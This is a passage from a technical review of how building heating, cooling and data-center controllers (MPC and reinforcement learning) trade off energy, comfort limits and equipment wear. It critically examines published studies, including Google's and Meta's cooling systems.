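The hard constraint's main advantage appeared in buildings the researchers had not used for tuning. On 48 new buildings, the best penalty from the training scenarios, 10,000, was 3.9% worse than the hard constraint. The gap was 11.6% in Phoenix and zero in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore, because the shadow price varies with building and climate. A penalty is safe only if it is far above every likely shadow price, in which case it acts as a hard constraint. However, these controllers planned only one five-minute step ahead, and fixed rules handled night setbacks and morning warm-up. A strict limit can be especially expensive during warm-up, so a controller that plans warm-up might behave differently.

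### Letting the training program set the price

Most RL agents have no solver that can enforce a limit. Constrained RL instead looks for the policy, meaning the rule for choosing actions, that uses the least energy while keeping the expected violation at or below a chosen level d. During training, the program repeatedly adjusts a weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

λ ← λ + η(J − d), kept between 0 and λ_max

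J is the current estimate of the total violation, usually discounted like the reward, and η is a step size. Suppose d is 2 Kh, the estimate is 6 Kh and η is 0.05. The multiplier rises by 0.2, which increases the penalty for discomfort, and the agent learns to heat more. If the violation falls below 2 Kh, the multiplier decreases. When training goes well, the multiplier settles at a value that produces the violation the designer specified.

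With this method, a person chooses d, which is easier to explain to a resident than a weight, and an engineer chooses η and λ_max. But the limit applies to an average over the training conditions, so many comfortable nights can offset one very cold one. The agent also breaks the limit while it is still learning.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Heat Pump Control* (Zhang, Frison and colleagues, 2024; published by the European Control Conference in July 2026) applies constrained RL to home heating in a simulator the team developed. It uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns a policy and an estimate of its value together. Zhang and colleagues point out that the optimum is at the edge of the comfort limit, since any extra warmth uses energy. A small error in the learned policy is therefore enough to make the house too cold.

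Their alternative to the multiplier was a logarithmic barrier. The basic form adds a cost of −μ ln(d − J), where J is the violation, d is its limit and μ is a small number. With d at 2 Kh, the cost is zero when the violation is 1 Kh, 2.3μ at 1.9 Kh and 4.6μ at 1.99 Kh. The rising cost pushes the policy back before it reaches the limit. The basic barrier works only if some violation is permitted, because no policy can have a violation below zero.

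### One house and twelve weights

Earlier comparisons of MPC and RL usually gave each method its own treatment of comfort, so nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the algorithm. Liebeskind and colleagues separated the effect of the algorithm from that of the comfort treatment in a November 2026 study of a single BOPTEST house. The simulated house is in Brussels and has 192 m² of floor space, a family of five, a heat pump, underfloor heating and no cooling. The controller set the heat pump's compressor every 15 minutes.

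The comfort band was centered on 22.5 °C. Its limits were 0.5 to 3 K from the center when the family was home and 3 to 10 K when it was out, with new values drawn at random for each test period. The researchers ran MPC and two RL algorithms, SAC and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), at twelve weights from 0.02 to 2. These weights apply to scaled energy. A weight of 1 equals about 4 kWh per Kh for the whole house, so the range was roughly 0.08 to 8 kWh per Kh.

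For the hard formulation, MPC used a weight of 1,000, and both RL algorithms used a Lagrange multiplier with d = 0 and a cap of 100. After a separate search for good training settings, the team trained each RL configuration five times, with each run equivalent to about 34 years of operation.

At the lowest weights, the best policy was not to heat at all. The house then accumulated 2,390 Kh in two weeks, an average of about 7 K outside the band. The optimizers were working correctly, since at 0.08 kWh per Kh even this much discomfort added less to the objective than heating would have. MPC started to heat at a weight between 0.07 and 0.11, and the RL agents started at lower weights. Part of the reason may be that MPC planned 24 hours ahead and gave no value to warmth left in the house after that.

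Energy use was most sensitive to the weight between about 0.05 and 0.4 (0.2 to 1.6 kWh per Kh). Above that range, increasing the weight brought diminishing returns. Raising it from 0.375 to 2 increased MPC's energy use by 3% and cut its violations by a factor of 2.2. For the RL agents, energy use rose by 5% and 9%, and violations fell by a factor of about seven. The results below, for the largest weight and for the hard formulation, are averages over three two-week test periods outside summer.

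| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (Kh) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedback control | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG, weight 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| MPC, hard | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC with multiplier | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG with multiplier | 2.76 | 12.7 |

At a weight of 2, the three algorithms differed by at most about 2% in energy use. Switching to the hard formulation raised energy use by 7% for MPC, 33% for SAC and 30% for DDPG. Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the formulation and the weight affect energy use more than the choice of algorithm. The energy results support this, but at the same weight the RL agents had twice as much comfort violation as MPC.

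Avoiding the last few Kelvin-hours (Kh) of discomfort, each equivalent to one hour at one degree too cold, took much more energy than avoiding the earlier ones. Between weights of 0.05 and 0.4, avoiding 1 Kh took between 0.08 and 0.6 kWh for the whole house. Going from a weight of 2 to the hard formulation took about 13 kWh per Kh in MPC, 25 in SAC and 75 in DDPG, and few residents would knowingly use 75 kWh for that improvement.

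The 30% figure for RL also needs care, because a different cap on the multiplier would probably have given a different energy penalty. The researchers set d to zero, and a violation can't be negative, so J − d was never negative and the update could never lower the multiplier. Some violation was unavoidable because a test could start with the house outside the band and there was no cooling. The multiplier therefore reached its cap of 100, fifty times the largest fixed weight, in all ten runs.

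Not all of the extra energy went toward better comfort. MPC with an ordinary weight of 2 used less energy than both agents with multipliers and had less violation. When Liebeskind and colleagues trained SAC with a fixed weight of 100, violations fell to 3.8 Kh, about half the level with the multiplier, but SAC used even more energy.

This is a careful comparison, but it covers one house in one climate. The controllers received perfect weather forecasts, and the MPC model was built from data from the same simulation that MPC later controlled. MPC also had forecasts of the heat from people and appliances, which the RL agents did not get. MPC did better than the agents in the two cold test periods, while SAC did better in the mildest period.

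In Chen and colleagues' multi-zone buildings, by contrast, the choice of algorithm mattered a great deal. On the competition's hidden buildings, their MPC controllers scored about 0.012 and their best RL policy 0.035 (lower is better). For RL, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), another common algorithm, and tried three ways of handling comfort. One used the competition's fixed weights, and another used a Lagrange multiplier. The third was projection, which replaces the agent's action with the nearest one that a thermal model predicts will keep the zone in its band.

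Projection kept rooms comfortable from the start, with a comfort loss early in training about 150 times smaller than with the other methods. But after about 1.3 million steps, its energy use and carbon emissions began to rise, and the researchers could not identify the cause. By three million steps, the multiplier method gave the best overall result, although each method had only two runs of that length.

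With the fixed weights, PPO never learned to stay inside the band, even though the weight on comfort was about four times the shadow price, which in theory made staying inside the best policy. Chen and colleagues suspect that the agent had trouble telling which zone had caused a problem, since all zones shared one reward. They also used standard training settings, whereas Liebeskind and colleagues ran 128 trials for each weight, so a lack of tuning may have contributed.

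The multiplier didn't settle here either, even though Chen and colleagues allowed a small average violation. It was still rising at the end of training, at 61 in one run and 50 in the other. Violations fell below the permitted level only when the simulated building happened to be almost empty. The multiplier can settle at a sensible value only if designers set a discomfort limit that the building can meet.

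### An allowance of Kelvin-hours

Shi and Jones use such a level directly in MPC, without training an agent. The user, who may be a resident or a building operator, specifies an average allowance α in Kelvin-hours per time step. After each step the controller updates a running balance:

η(t) = η(t−1) + K(α − v(t))

It then widens the comfort band on both sides by

δ = min(max(η/Δt, 0), δ_max) − ε

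η is the balance, K is a gain and Δt is the length of a step in hours. The safety margin ε covers errors in the model's predictions, and δ_max limits the widening. At the start, or after the controller has used more than its allowance, the band is narrower than the nominal one by ε. As unused allowance builds up, the band widens, and the controller lets the room move toward the new limit to minimize energy.

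Shi and Jones used K = 0.25 and 15-minute steps, so each unused Kelvin-hour widens the band by 1 K, up to the maximum. An allowance of 0.02 Kh per step comes to 1.92 Kh a day, equivalent to about two hours at one degree too cold. Most people can picture that, so this is the easiest of the four formulations to discuss with a resident. An engineer still has to choose the gain, the safety margin and the maximum widening.

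The controller stays close to its allowance. In the same simulated Brussels house, over the two weeks around the peak heating day, an allowance of 0.02 produced an average violation between 0.0194 and 0.0200 with four prediction models and several levels of sensor and forecast error. An ordinary penalty could reach a similar average, but only after trial and error, and with most of the discomfort near the start of the period. In a simulated Milan apartment, two rooms that shared a heat pump had separate allowances of 0.02 and 0.05 and ended at 0.0194 and 0.0491.

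This accuracy raises the question of whether an allowance invites the controller to use it up. To a large extent it does, because an unused allowance widens the band whether or not the energy saved is worth the discomfort. The results in the Brussels house show how little the extra discomfort bought:

| Setting | Violation over two weeks | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|
| Default controller | 9.7 Kh | – |
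| Allowance of 0.005 | 6.2 Kh | 31.9% |
| Allowance of 0.02 | 26.6 Kh | 33.4% |
| Allowance of 0.05 | 66.7 Kh | 35.7% |

The smallest allowance provided most of the saving and was more comfortable than the default controller. The largest allowance led to about eleven times as much comfort violation as the smallest and saved about 25 kWh more for the whole house, or about 0.4 kWh per kelvin-hour (Kh) of additional violation. A resident willing to use half a kilowatt-hour to avoid an hour at one degree too cold would have been better off with the smallest allowance, but the controller cannot tell from the user's setting how much energy the resident would use to avoid that discomfort.

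The average also includes hours when nobody is home. On weekdays the simulated family is out for 13 hours, during which the band widens to 16 to 30 °C and violations are practically impossible. With an allowance of 0.02, about 1 Kh accumulates in that time, and the controller can use it when the family returns. An average violation of 0.08 K over the whole week becomes about 0.13 K if all of it falls in occupied hours. Counting only occupied hours would make the allowance better match what people feel.

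Shi and Jones also tested the method in an occupied house in Switzerland with a heat pump and underfloor heating. They controlled one floor and treated it as always occupied. Following feedback from the residents, they set the lower comfort limit at 21.5 °C in dull weather and as low as 19.5 °C in strong sunshine. They counted only violations on the cold side. The band could widen by at most 0.5 K. Each test lasted six days in the first half of 2026.

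| Controller | Allowance (Kh/day) | Violation (Kh/day) | Heating (kWh/day) | Outdoor average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's default | – | 0.2 | 97 | 8.1 °C |
| Allowance of 0.015 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 84 | 6.3 °C |
| Allowance of 0.030 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 63 | 9.7 °C |
| Allowance of 0.050 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 27 | 12.6 °C |

The method worked with real sensors, real weather and people who opened windows. In the first two tests with an allowance, the controller used nearly all of it, and the house had 7 to 14 times as much violation as under the manufacturer's control. The weather differed too much between tests to work out from the heating figures how much energy this saved, and Shi and Jones do not make that comparison.

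In the mildest test, the controller used only a little over half of its allowance, leaving about 12 Kh. Heating fell to almost nothing in the last three days, but the house didn't get cold enough to use the rest. The formula limits how far the band can widen but not how much allowance can build up. If a cold spell had followed, the controller could have kept the house half a degree below the band for about a day and a half before the band began to narrow. Letting unused allowance expire after a day or so would prevent this but would give up some of the energy savings.

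Tests of ordinary MPC in the same house illustrate why a user might still prefer an allowance. In two-day tests with penalties of 50, 5 and 1, the average violation was 0.5, 1.5 and 5.2 Kh a day. The weather accounts for some of the difference, but a resident choosing between penalties of 5 and 1 could not have predicted either result. An allowance could also be combined with a penalty, so that the controller widens the band only when the energy saved justifies the discomfort. The resident would then have to set both the amount of discomfort allowed and the energy each Kelvin-hour of it should save.

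## Equipment wear: cycling, switching and limits on actuators

An objective that includes only energy and comfort omits the cost of equipment wear, which the owner pays years later when a compressor or valve motor fails. A controller can keep a room inside its comfort band on little energy and still start the compressor every ten minutes. Engineers call this short cycling when the starts are frequent enough to wear the compressor faster or make it inefficient.

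### What a start does to a compressor

A running heat pump keeps refrigerant at high pressure on one side of the circuit and low pressure on the other. After it stops, the pressures even out and refrigerant drifts toward the coldest part of the circuit. If that is the compressor, the refrigerant mixes with the lubricating oil. At the next start, the compressor uses electricity to rebuild the pressure difference before it delivers much heat, and its bearings may run short of oil until the oil returns. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, 2026) calls the number of starts a primary driver of wear and eventual failure.

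Valves and dampers wear as they move, because every correction uses the same gears, seals and small motor. Fast ramps also make pressures and flows overshoot, which other control loops then have to correct.

Rating standards describe the energy wasted by cycling with a degradation coefficient, C_d:

relative efficiency = 1 − C_d(1 − L)

L is the load as a fraction of the machine's capacity. If C_d is 0.2, for example, a heat pump that cycles to meet half of its full load is 10% less efficient than one running steadily. The formula has no term for the number of starts, so a simulator that relies on it will calculate the same energy use for five long runs a day as for fifty short ones.

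### Why energy and comfort scores allow cycling

A building stores heat, so short interruptions barely change the room temperature. For a heat pump that is either off or at full output Q, the temperature swing is roughly

ΔT = L(1 − L)Q / (fC)

where f is the number of starts per hour and C is the building's heat capacity, 6.5 kWh/°C for the Indiana house. Assume that this house has a 12 kW on/off heat pump meeting a 6 kW load. With six starts an hour, the temperature swings by 0.08 °C, which nobody would notice. With one start every two hours, it swings by 0.9 °C. An objective that penalizes every departure from the setpoint would prefer 144 starts a day to 12.

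A comfort band helps reduce switching, but the cheapest temperature to maintain in winter is at the bottom of the band, where a tiny sensor error can turn the heating on or off.

A short list of permitted actions can also cause switching. In *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025) simulated an office cooling system controlled by a deep Q-network (DQN), an RL algorithm that picks from a fixed list. Its outdoor-air damper could open to 20, 47, 73 or 100% during occupied hours. If the best opening is 60%, DQN may alternate between 47 and 73%, which engineers call hunting. The reward covered only energy, temperature and humidity, so it did not penalize this movement. An algorithm that could choose any opening gave steadier control, and DQN used 74% more energy, largely because it kept the chilled water colder than necessary. Guo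 and colleagues plot the hunting but do not count the movements.

### A price on each start

The most direct remedy adds the number of starts to the objective:

minimize Σ (energy cost + w v_t + c n_t), with c = replacement cost / rated starts

The comfort term w v_t is the same as before, and n_t is 1 if the compressor starts in step t and 0 otherwise. Suppose a compressor costs $4,000 to replace and is rated for 100,000 starts. Each start then costs 4 cents, which buys 0.27 kWh of electricity at the $0.15 per kWh that Mulayim and colleagues used in Indiana.

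Whether stopping a heat pump is worth a restart depends on how long the stop lasts. Suppose it is 20 °C inside the Indiana house and 10 °C outside, and that a variable-speed heat pump would otherwise run steadily. Suppose also that it always delivers 3 kWh of heat per kWh of electricity and that reheating the house takes as long as the stop. Stopping then saves electricity only because the house loses less heat while it is cooler.

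| Pause | Temperature drop | Electricity saved | Value | Wear from restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.06 °C | 0.001 kWh | 0.01 cents | 4 cents |
| 1 hour | 0.75 °C | 0.12 kWh | 1.8 cents | 4 cents |
| 2 hours | 1.5 °C | 0.49 kWh | 7.4 cents | 4 cents |

The saving grows roughly with the square of the pause's length, so a pause breaks even at about an hour and a half. If starts carry no penalty, all three pauses improve the energy score, including the five-minute one.

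However, dividing the replacement cost by the rated starts assumes that the compressor will fail because of its starts. A compressor would have to start 18 times a day to use up 100,000 starts in 15 years. One that starts five times a day will probably fail from something else first, so an extra start may cost almost nothing. At 144 starts a day, the compressor would reach its rating in under two years, and the estimate of 4 cents per start would be realistic.

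Ahmed and colleagues included a cost of 1.3 cents per start in an RL reward. They calculated it by dividing about €2,000 by about 150,000 starts, but cite no manufacturer for either figure. They trained the SAC and PPO algorithms with this reward and tested them over two 14-day periods in BOPTEST's simulated heat pump house.

| Period | Controller | Starts per day | Discomfort (Kh) | Energy cost against baseline |
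|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak heating | Baseline | 1.07 | 8.4 | – |
| Peak heating | SAC | 0 | 0.8 | +11% |
| Peak heating | PPO | 4.29 | 6.9 | −31% |
| Typical heating | Baseline | 1.50 | 9.4 | – |
| Typical heating | SAC | 0 | 6.3 | +53% |
| Typical heating | PPO | 2.64 | 9.1 | −38% |

PPO started the compressor more often than the baseline, even though its reward penalized each start. The penalty was probably too small to matter, since one Kelvin-hour of discomfort was penalized as much as 75 starts.

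SAC's count of zero is also less impressive than it looks, because the software treated the compressor as running at anything above 0.1% of capacity. Ahmed and colleagues put the minimum for a real variable-speed machine at 10 to 20%. SAC's average command in the typical period was 9.8%, so a real heat pump would have had to stop and restart for much of that period. The paper also reports no SAC run without the penalty on starts, so it is unclear whether the penalty or the algorithm kept the compressor on.

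The wear that SAC avoids does not justify its extra electricity. BOPTEST reports cost per square meter, and the paper's figure of 3.5 kWh for two weeks of peak heating is plausible only if it is also per square meter. For a 192 m² house, SAC's extra cost in the peak period is about €20, while the 15 starts it avoided were worth €0.20. Even at PPO's 4.29 starts a day, reaching 150,000 starts would take 96 years. The reduction in discomfort is a better argument for SAC.

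### Penalties on movement

Many controllers set a fan speed or valve position instead of switching a machine on and off. The usual remedy is to penalize the change from one step to the next:

penalty = β Σ |u_k − u_(k−1)|

where u_k is the command at step k and β is a weight. Some designers square the change or take its logarithm, and this affects what kind of movement the controller prefers. Suppose a fan has to go from off to speed 3. With the linear penalty, one jump of three costs the same as three single steps. Squaring makes the jump three times as expensive (9 against 3). The logarithmic form, ln(1 + |change|), makes it cheaper, at 1.4 against 2.1. Squaring therefore suits equipment that sudden changes damage, while the logarithm suits equipment that wears with each adjustment. None of the three separates a start from a change of speed, so a compressor may need its own price per start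 as well.

*Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on the trade-offs of smoothing control actions. The researchers simulated a seven-zone office in Hebei, China, where a controller set seven fans to off, low, medium or high every five minutes. They tested ten controllers with no movement penalty, a logarithmic penalty and a linear penalty. They measured fluctuation by squaring each fan's change in speed setting and summing the results across the seven fans. The table shows results for four of the controllers, averaged over three training runs.

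| Controller | Penalty | Energy (kWh) | PPD | Fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | None | 156.8 | 13.5% | 10.4 |
| MPC | Linear | 171.1 | 16.0% | 4.4 |
| PPO | None | 154.8 | 12.4% | 9.8 |
| PPO | Linear | 159.7 | 13.6% | 4.0 |
| DreamerV3 | None | 149.4 | 9.9% | 8.4 |
| DreamerV3 | Linear | 155.0 | 12.8% | 4.2 |
| The team's own (CAL) | None | 138.0 | 7.1% | 6.9 |
| The team's own (CAL) | Linear | 137.6 | 7.2% | 2.1 |

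A fluctuation of 10.4 averages about 1.5 per fan, as if every fan changed speed at every step. The linear penalty cut fluctuation by about half to two-thirds in all ten controllers. However, nine of them used 3 to 9% more energy, and eight of those nine also had higher predicted dissatisfaction (PPD). The logarithmic penalty usually raised energy use and PPD less, but it also reduced fluctuation less. For example, MPC's fluctuation fell to 8.0, its energy use rose to 167.7 kWh and its PPD stayed the same.

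Yang and colleagues write that smoothing saves energy by reducing overshoot. In their results, this holds at best for CAL, whose energy use hardly changed. CAL compares each possible action with leaving the settings alone, using a forecast of how the room would then behave. This may explain why it could drop so many adjustments without losing anything. CAL is also the team's own method, and they do not say how much they tuned the others. *ADAPT* (2026) also penalizes switching fan modes in its RL reward, citing mechanical wear.

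A penalty can also look further back than one step. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared the ordinary squared change with a third-order version:

penalty = λ(u_k − 3u_(k−1) + 3u_(k−2) − u_(k−3))²

With λ = 1, the third-order penalty adds 6 in total when equipment switches on once and stays on, but 16 per switch when it switches at every step. The ordinary squared change adds 1 per switch in both cases, so the third-order version better targets rapid alternation. In a simulated two-zone building, Ahmed and colleagues report 60% fewer switching events, but give no energy or comfort figures for that result. In two of their other tests, which simulated walking and running, the third-order penalty reduced the average reward by about 30%.

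### Minimum run times, ramp limits and longer intervals

A minimum on-time is a hard constraint. For an on/off command u, the rule is

u_j ≥ u_k − u_(k−1) for j = k, …, k + N_on − 1

If the machine starts at step k, it has to stay on for at least N_on steps. A matching rule sets the minimum off-time. An engineer can take both minimum times from an equipment manual without estimating the cost of a start, but the on/off decisions make the MPC problem harder to solve.

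These rules still allow frequent cycling. With ten minutes on and ten minutes off, a compressor can start 72 times a day, which would use up 100,000 starts in under four years. The rules have little effect on comfort in a heavy building. In the Indiana example, ten-minute runs produce a temperature swing of 0.15 °C and half-hour runs produce 0.46 °C. A small room with little stored heat would swing much more.

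The energy lost to minimum run times can matter in cold storage. *Holding the Cold* (2026) models industrial refrigeration compressors that are most efficient at full capacity. Running one at full capacity for its minimum time typically makes the rooms colder than required. The compressor can then stay off for a while, but the colder rooms let in more heat, so some of the stored cooling is lost. The best run length balances this loss against the efficiency of full output.

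A ramp limit, |u_k − u_(k−1)| ≤ Δ_max, restricts how fast a command can change. If a 12 kW heat pump can increase its output by only 5% of capacity per minute, it takes 20 minutes to reach full output and delivers 2 kWh less heat than it would with an immediate start. This would leave the Indiana house about 0.3 °C cooler. That is a small drop if the controller plans for it, but the delay is more of a problem if a meeting room suddenly fills up.

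Designers can also make the controller act less often. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) tried up to 12 actions an hour in simulation and found no substantial improvement over two. They chose half-hour steps to avoid short cycling, then ran the agent in an occupied house in Madrid from March 24 to April 5, 2026. The agent set the heat pump's water temperature and opened or closed the underfloor heating valves.

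The water temperature stayed near 34 °C, which Manjavacas and colleagues take as a sign of steady operation. But they don't report how often the compressor started, and they did not run an ordinary controller for comparison. Half-hourly commands also can't stop a heat pump's internal controls from cycling it on and off between commands. When a valve's wireless relay lost its connection, the valve could stay in the wrong position until the next command. The half-hour interval still seems a sensible compromise for slow underfloor heating, but waiting that long would be a bigger problem for a system that heats air.

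A more realistic model can also discourage switching. *Data-Driven Stochastic Control of Delayed Air-Conditioning Systems* (2026) combines a penalty per switch with a clock that records the time since the unit last switched off. In the model, the unit must repeat its full warm-up after every stop, so a brief stop also reduces cooling later.

### Protection below the learned controller

Unlike all of these remedies, local protection does not depend on the learned controller's objective, model or schedule being right. Ordinary equipment often has a timer that blocks a quick restart, and a thermostat with a gap between its on and off temperatures. A supervisory controller that sends only setpoints cannot override either one.

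In the Indiana field test, the objective that Mulayim and colleagues gave their MPC controller covered energy, peak power and discomfort but not equipment wear. The manufacturer's controls still ran the compressor and fan, which limits the damage a bad policy can do, but an hourly setpoint that moves up and down can still cause extra starts.

Guo and colleagues limited the agent's actions partly to protect equipment. Their simulated fan could not run below 10% of full speed, so the agent could not turn it off while the chiller was running. In a physical test cell in Berkeley, a separate safety program could also overrule the agent. On one hot day the agent left the chilled water too warm, and the program did not lower the water temperature until an hour later. The delay made the room less comfortable, which shows the trade-off in choosing when such a program should act. Chiller plants need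 more elaborate protection, which the next section covers.

Local protection works best when the training simulator includes it. Otherwise, the agent may learn to rely on quick restarts that the protection blocks on the real machine, leaving the room colder than in simulation.

### How many objectives include wear

Ahmed and colleagues write that most RL studies reward only comfort and energy cost, and that cycling is "rarely measured and almost never optimised", but they don't provide a count, and there is no reliable percentage. Sinergym, a standard tool, has no term for wear in its standard reward, and Wang, Willes and colleagues (2023) used that reward unchanged in *A Comparison of Classical and Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for HVAC Control*. Yang and colleagues penalized control movement in their office test but went back to a Sinergym reward without such a penalty for their data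 center test. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues name equipment operability as one of the three main concerns in HVAC control, yet the typical RL reward in their review has terms only for energy cost and comfort.

Evidence on actual wear is weaker still. The studies above that report fewer starts or less movement found these reductions in simulation, over periods far too short for a machine to wear out, and none compared repair records or lifetimes. A 60% reduction in switching may well extend equipment life, but estimating by how many years requires knowing how the particular machine fails. Owners could start collecting that evidence cheaply, since a power meter is enough to count compressor starts and many building management systems already record valve positions.

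## Cooling plants and data centers: minimizing energy under safety limits

Servers make the objective simpler because they have no preferences. They need air within a specified range of temperature and humidity, and the operator usually gains little by cooling them further. A designer can therefore minimize energy, and sometimes water use, while keeping temperature, humidity and pressure within limits. The potential savings are large because cooling typically takes 30 to 40% of a data center's energy, according to *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

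Mistakes in cooling a data center can also be far more expensive than mistakes in heating a home. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* that nearly 20% of high-impact data center incidents cause losses of more than $1 million. Operators therefore often run their plants conservatively, which wastes energy but leaves a margin for error.

### What has to stay within limits

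In a typical data center, chillers and cooling towers produce cold water, and air-handling units on the server floor use that water to cool air. Fans blow the cooled air into corridors called cold aisles. The servers draw it in and blow hot air into separate hot aisles. Pressure has to be higher in the cold aisle so that air flows through the servers instead of leaking back around them.

Most of the savings come from moving less air or producing cold water more efficiently. Fan power grows with roughly the cube of fan speed, so a fan that runs 10% slower uses about 27% less power (1 − 0.9³ = 0.27). But less air makes the aisles warmer. The controller can compensate by letting more cold water into the air-handling units, but the pumps and chillers may then use more energy, so slowing the fans does not always reduce the plant's total energy use.

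Operators set different temperature limits for server rooms. The Chinese data center in Zhan and colleagues' study keeps its cold aisles below 25 °C, while Meta allows 18 to 30 °C and a relative humidity of 13 to 80% in most of its data centers. Looser limits leave more room to save energy, so percentage energy savings from different sites are hard to compare.

Chiller plants in ordinary buildings are an intermediate case. People still feel the result, but the plant's controller receives data only on water temperatures, flows and the state of the equipment, so limits on those quantities serve as a proxy for comfort.

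### Google's 40%

Google's first system made recommendations, and staff decided whether to carry them out. In *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, Evans and Gao (2016) describe neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy used by the whole building divided by the energy used by the computing equipment. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that a recommendation would not break a limit.

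The 40% was a reduction in the energy used for cooling, in tests at a live data center. Evans and Gao equate it to a 15% reduction in PUE overhead, the energy the building uses beyond the computing itself, which implies that cooling made up about three-eighths of the overhead. Suppose a data center has a PUE of 1.12, so it uses 12 kWh of overhead for every 100 kWh of computing. A 15% cut lowers the overhead to 10.2 kWh and the building's total from 112 to 110.2 kWh. That saves 1.6% of the total, which is still a lot of electricity at Google's scale.

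The published evidence is also thin. Evans and Gao show a graph of one typical test day, on which PUE dropped when staff switched the recommendations on and rose when they switched them off. This is good evidence of an effect on that day, but one day is not enough to estimate the average saving over a year.

### One five-minute cycle

The operators learned some new practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment instead of less. But they found that carrying out the advice took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the software could do it without them. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018) describe the system that followed, which controls the cooling directly. It repeats the same cycle every five minutes:

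1. Software in the cloud collects a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use. There are billions of possible combinations.
3. The software estimates how confident it is in each candidate and drops those with low confidence.
4. It checks candidates against safety limits written by the data center's operators, and selects the one that should use the least energy.
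5. The data center's local control system receives the chosen settings, checks them against its own separate limits, and carries them out if they pass.

At any point the operators can leave AI control, and the site's conventional rules take over.

Checking twice makes sense because the two checks can catch different faults. If a bug in the cloud software lets a dangerous setting through, the local system can still reject it. A local check is less useful against a setting that is acceptable now but will make the servers too warm in an hour. The system depends on its predictions to avoid such settings, which is a good reason to discard uncertain predictions.

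Energy used per unit of cooling was at first 12% lower than before AI control, and about 30% lower after nine months. Google had confined the system to a narrow operating range, so a wider range might have saved more. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and weather affects cooling efficiency. One of Google's operators praised the system for using winter conditions to produce colder water, so the season may explain part of the improvement.

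It is not entirely clear whether this system is RL. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* leaves it out of its confirmed cases for lack of a primary source showing that it uses RL. However, Luo and colleagues describe their own RL algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centers.

### A server floor and an airflow setpoint

A different team at Google applied MPC to the air-handling units on a server floor. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Lu and colleagues used a linear model and replanned every 30 seconds. In simplified form, the controller minimized

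Σ [q(x − x_set)² + r(u − u_min)²]

where x is a temperature or pressure, u is a fan speed or valve opening, and q and r are weights. The hard limits applied to the fans and valves, including how fast they could change. Temperature and pressure had only a soft penalty for missing their targets, and the team set those targets close to the upper limits.

Setting up the cooling for a new server floor normally takes weeks, but the controller learned its model in three hours by making small random changes to fans and valves, within a range that past operation suggested was safe. Lazic and colleagues also trained a model on a week of ordinary records, 56 times as much data, but running the cooling with that model cost 7% more. The existing controllers had kept conditions so steady that their records showed little about what happens when a fan speeds up.

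In their tests, MPC lowered the value of its objective function by 18% compared with the existing controllers when it regulated the same quantities, but it saved only 6% in dollars, because the squared terms in the objective don't correspond to electricity and water bills. A version that directly regulated cold-aisle temperature saved 9% in dollars. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) credits the project with a "17.9% cost reduction", which matches the 18% figure and so overstates the money saved. Each MPC test lasted only about a day, and Lazic and colleagues say a precise estimate would need longer experiments.

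Meta trained its agent in a physics-based simulator to avoid experimenting on real servers. Its data centers use outside air for cooling, and evaporate water when the air is too hot or dry. The agent controls one setpoint, the airflow from the supply fans. In training, it starts from conditions recorded at real sites, tries different airflows, and learns to imitate the choices that scored best. The simulator can also produce weather and server loads that have never occurred at the sites.

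In 2024 Meta reported that the agent had reduced fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average in one pilot region since 2021. By the cube rule, a 20% cut in fan energy requires only about 7% less airflow, so the change to the servers' environment was modest. Meta also reported that temperatures stayed within their limits and that it was extending the system to its other existing data centers. But these results come from a company blog post, which does not separate the pilot's savings from differences between years as a randomized trial would.

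### Two chiller plants run with Trane

Luo and colleagues describe in much more detail what it takes to run such a controller. They tested theirs with Trane Technologies for three months at each of two sites. One was a chiller plant serving several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a building with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The agent used 9% less energy than Trane's rules at the campus and 13% less at the mixed-use building.

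The comparison was better than most in this field. The agent and Trane's rules controlled the plant on alternate days, so both faced similar weather and a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each switch, then compared hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. Trane had also tuned its rules before the trial, which made them a stronger baseline.

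The savings may not hold for a whole year. Both tests took place as the seasons were changing, and the agent did best in cool weather and at low load. In hot weather the equipment runs close to full capacity, which leaves the agent fewer choices. A plant that does most of its work in a hot summer would probably save a smaller percentage of its energy.

#### Choosing among 100,000 actions

The agent's 12 commands included the water temperature of each chiller, the flow and pressure of the water, and the number of chillers, pumps and cooling towers in use. Even with four possible values for each continuous setting, there are about 10 million combinations. The agent narrowed these to the 100,000 or fewer that it scored by removing those that broke a rule and sampling mostly small changes from the current settings.

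Luo and colleagues sorted the limits into two kinds. The agent could guarantee that it respected the 59 limits on actions, such as a minimum chiller setpoint, because it chose the actions itself. Respecting the other 24 required a prediction, because they applied to measurements, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant. The researchers had considered adding violations to the objective as soft constraints, but found it very hard to get the people who ran the plants to specify penalties.

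They used ten neural networks instead of one and treated disagreement among them as uncertainty. A candidate stayed in the running only if

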